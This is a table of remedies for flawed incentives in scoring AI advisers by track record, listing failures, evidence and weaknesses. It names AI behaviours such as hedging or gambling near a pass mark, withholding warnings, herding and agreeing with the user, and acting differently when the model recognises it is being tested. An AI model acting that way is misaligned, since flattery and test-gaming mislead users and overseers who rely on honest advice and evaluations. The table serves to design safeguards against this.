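| Smooth rewards | Hedging and gambling near a pass mark | Theory | Poor advisers keep some influence |
| Bonuses for successful risky advice | Withheld warnings | Theory | False alarms if the bonus is too large |
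| Judging the reasoning | Luck, omitted conditions | Experiments on outcome bias | Rewards agreement and persuasive writing |
| Hiding advice from the evaluator until outcomes are known | Conformity | Prat's theory, and mixed evidence from the Federal Reserve | Less preparation, and slower detection of bad advice |
| Flip tests on copies | Herding, agreeing with the user | Forethought's proposal | Consistent but bad advice passes |
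| Models trained only on older text | Slow or scarce outcomes | Forethought's proposal | Leaked answers, and a different model from the one in use |
| Comparing scored and unscored answers | Record-seeking in general | Models respond to announced marking rules | Fails if the model recognizes the test |
| Limits on extreme advice | Harm from untruthful advisers | Dworczak and Smolin's theory | Weakens correct but extreme warnings |
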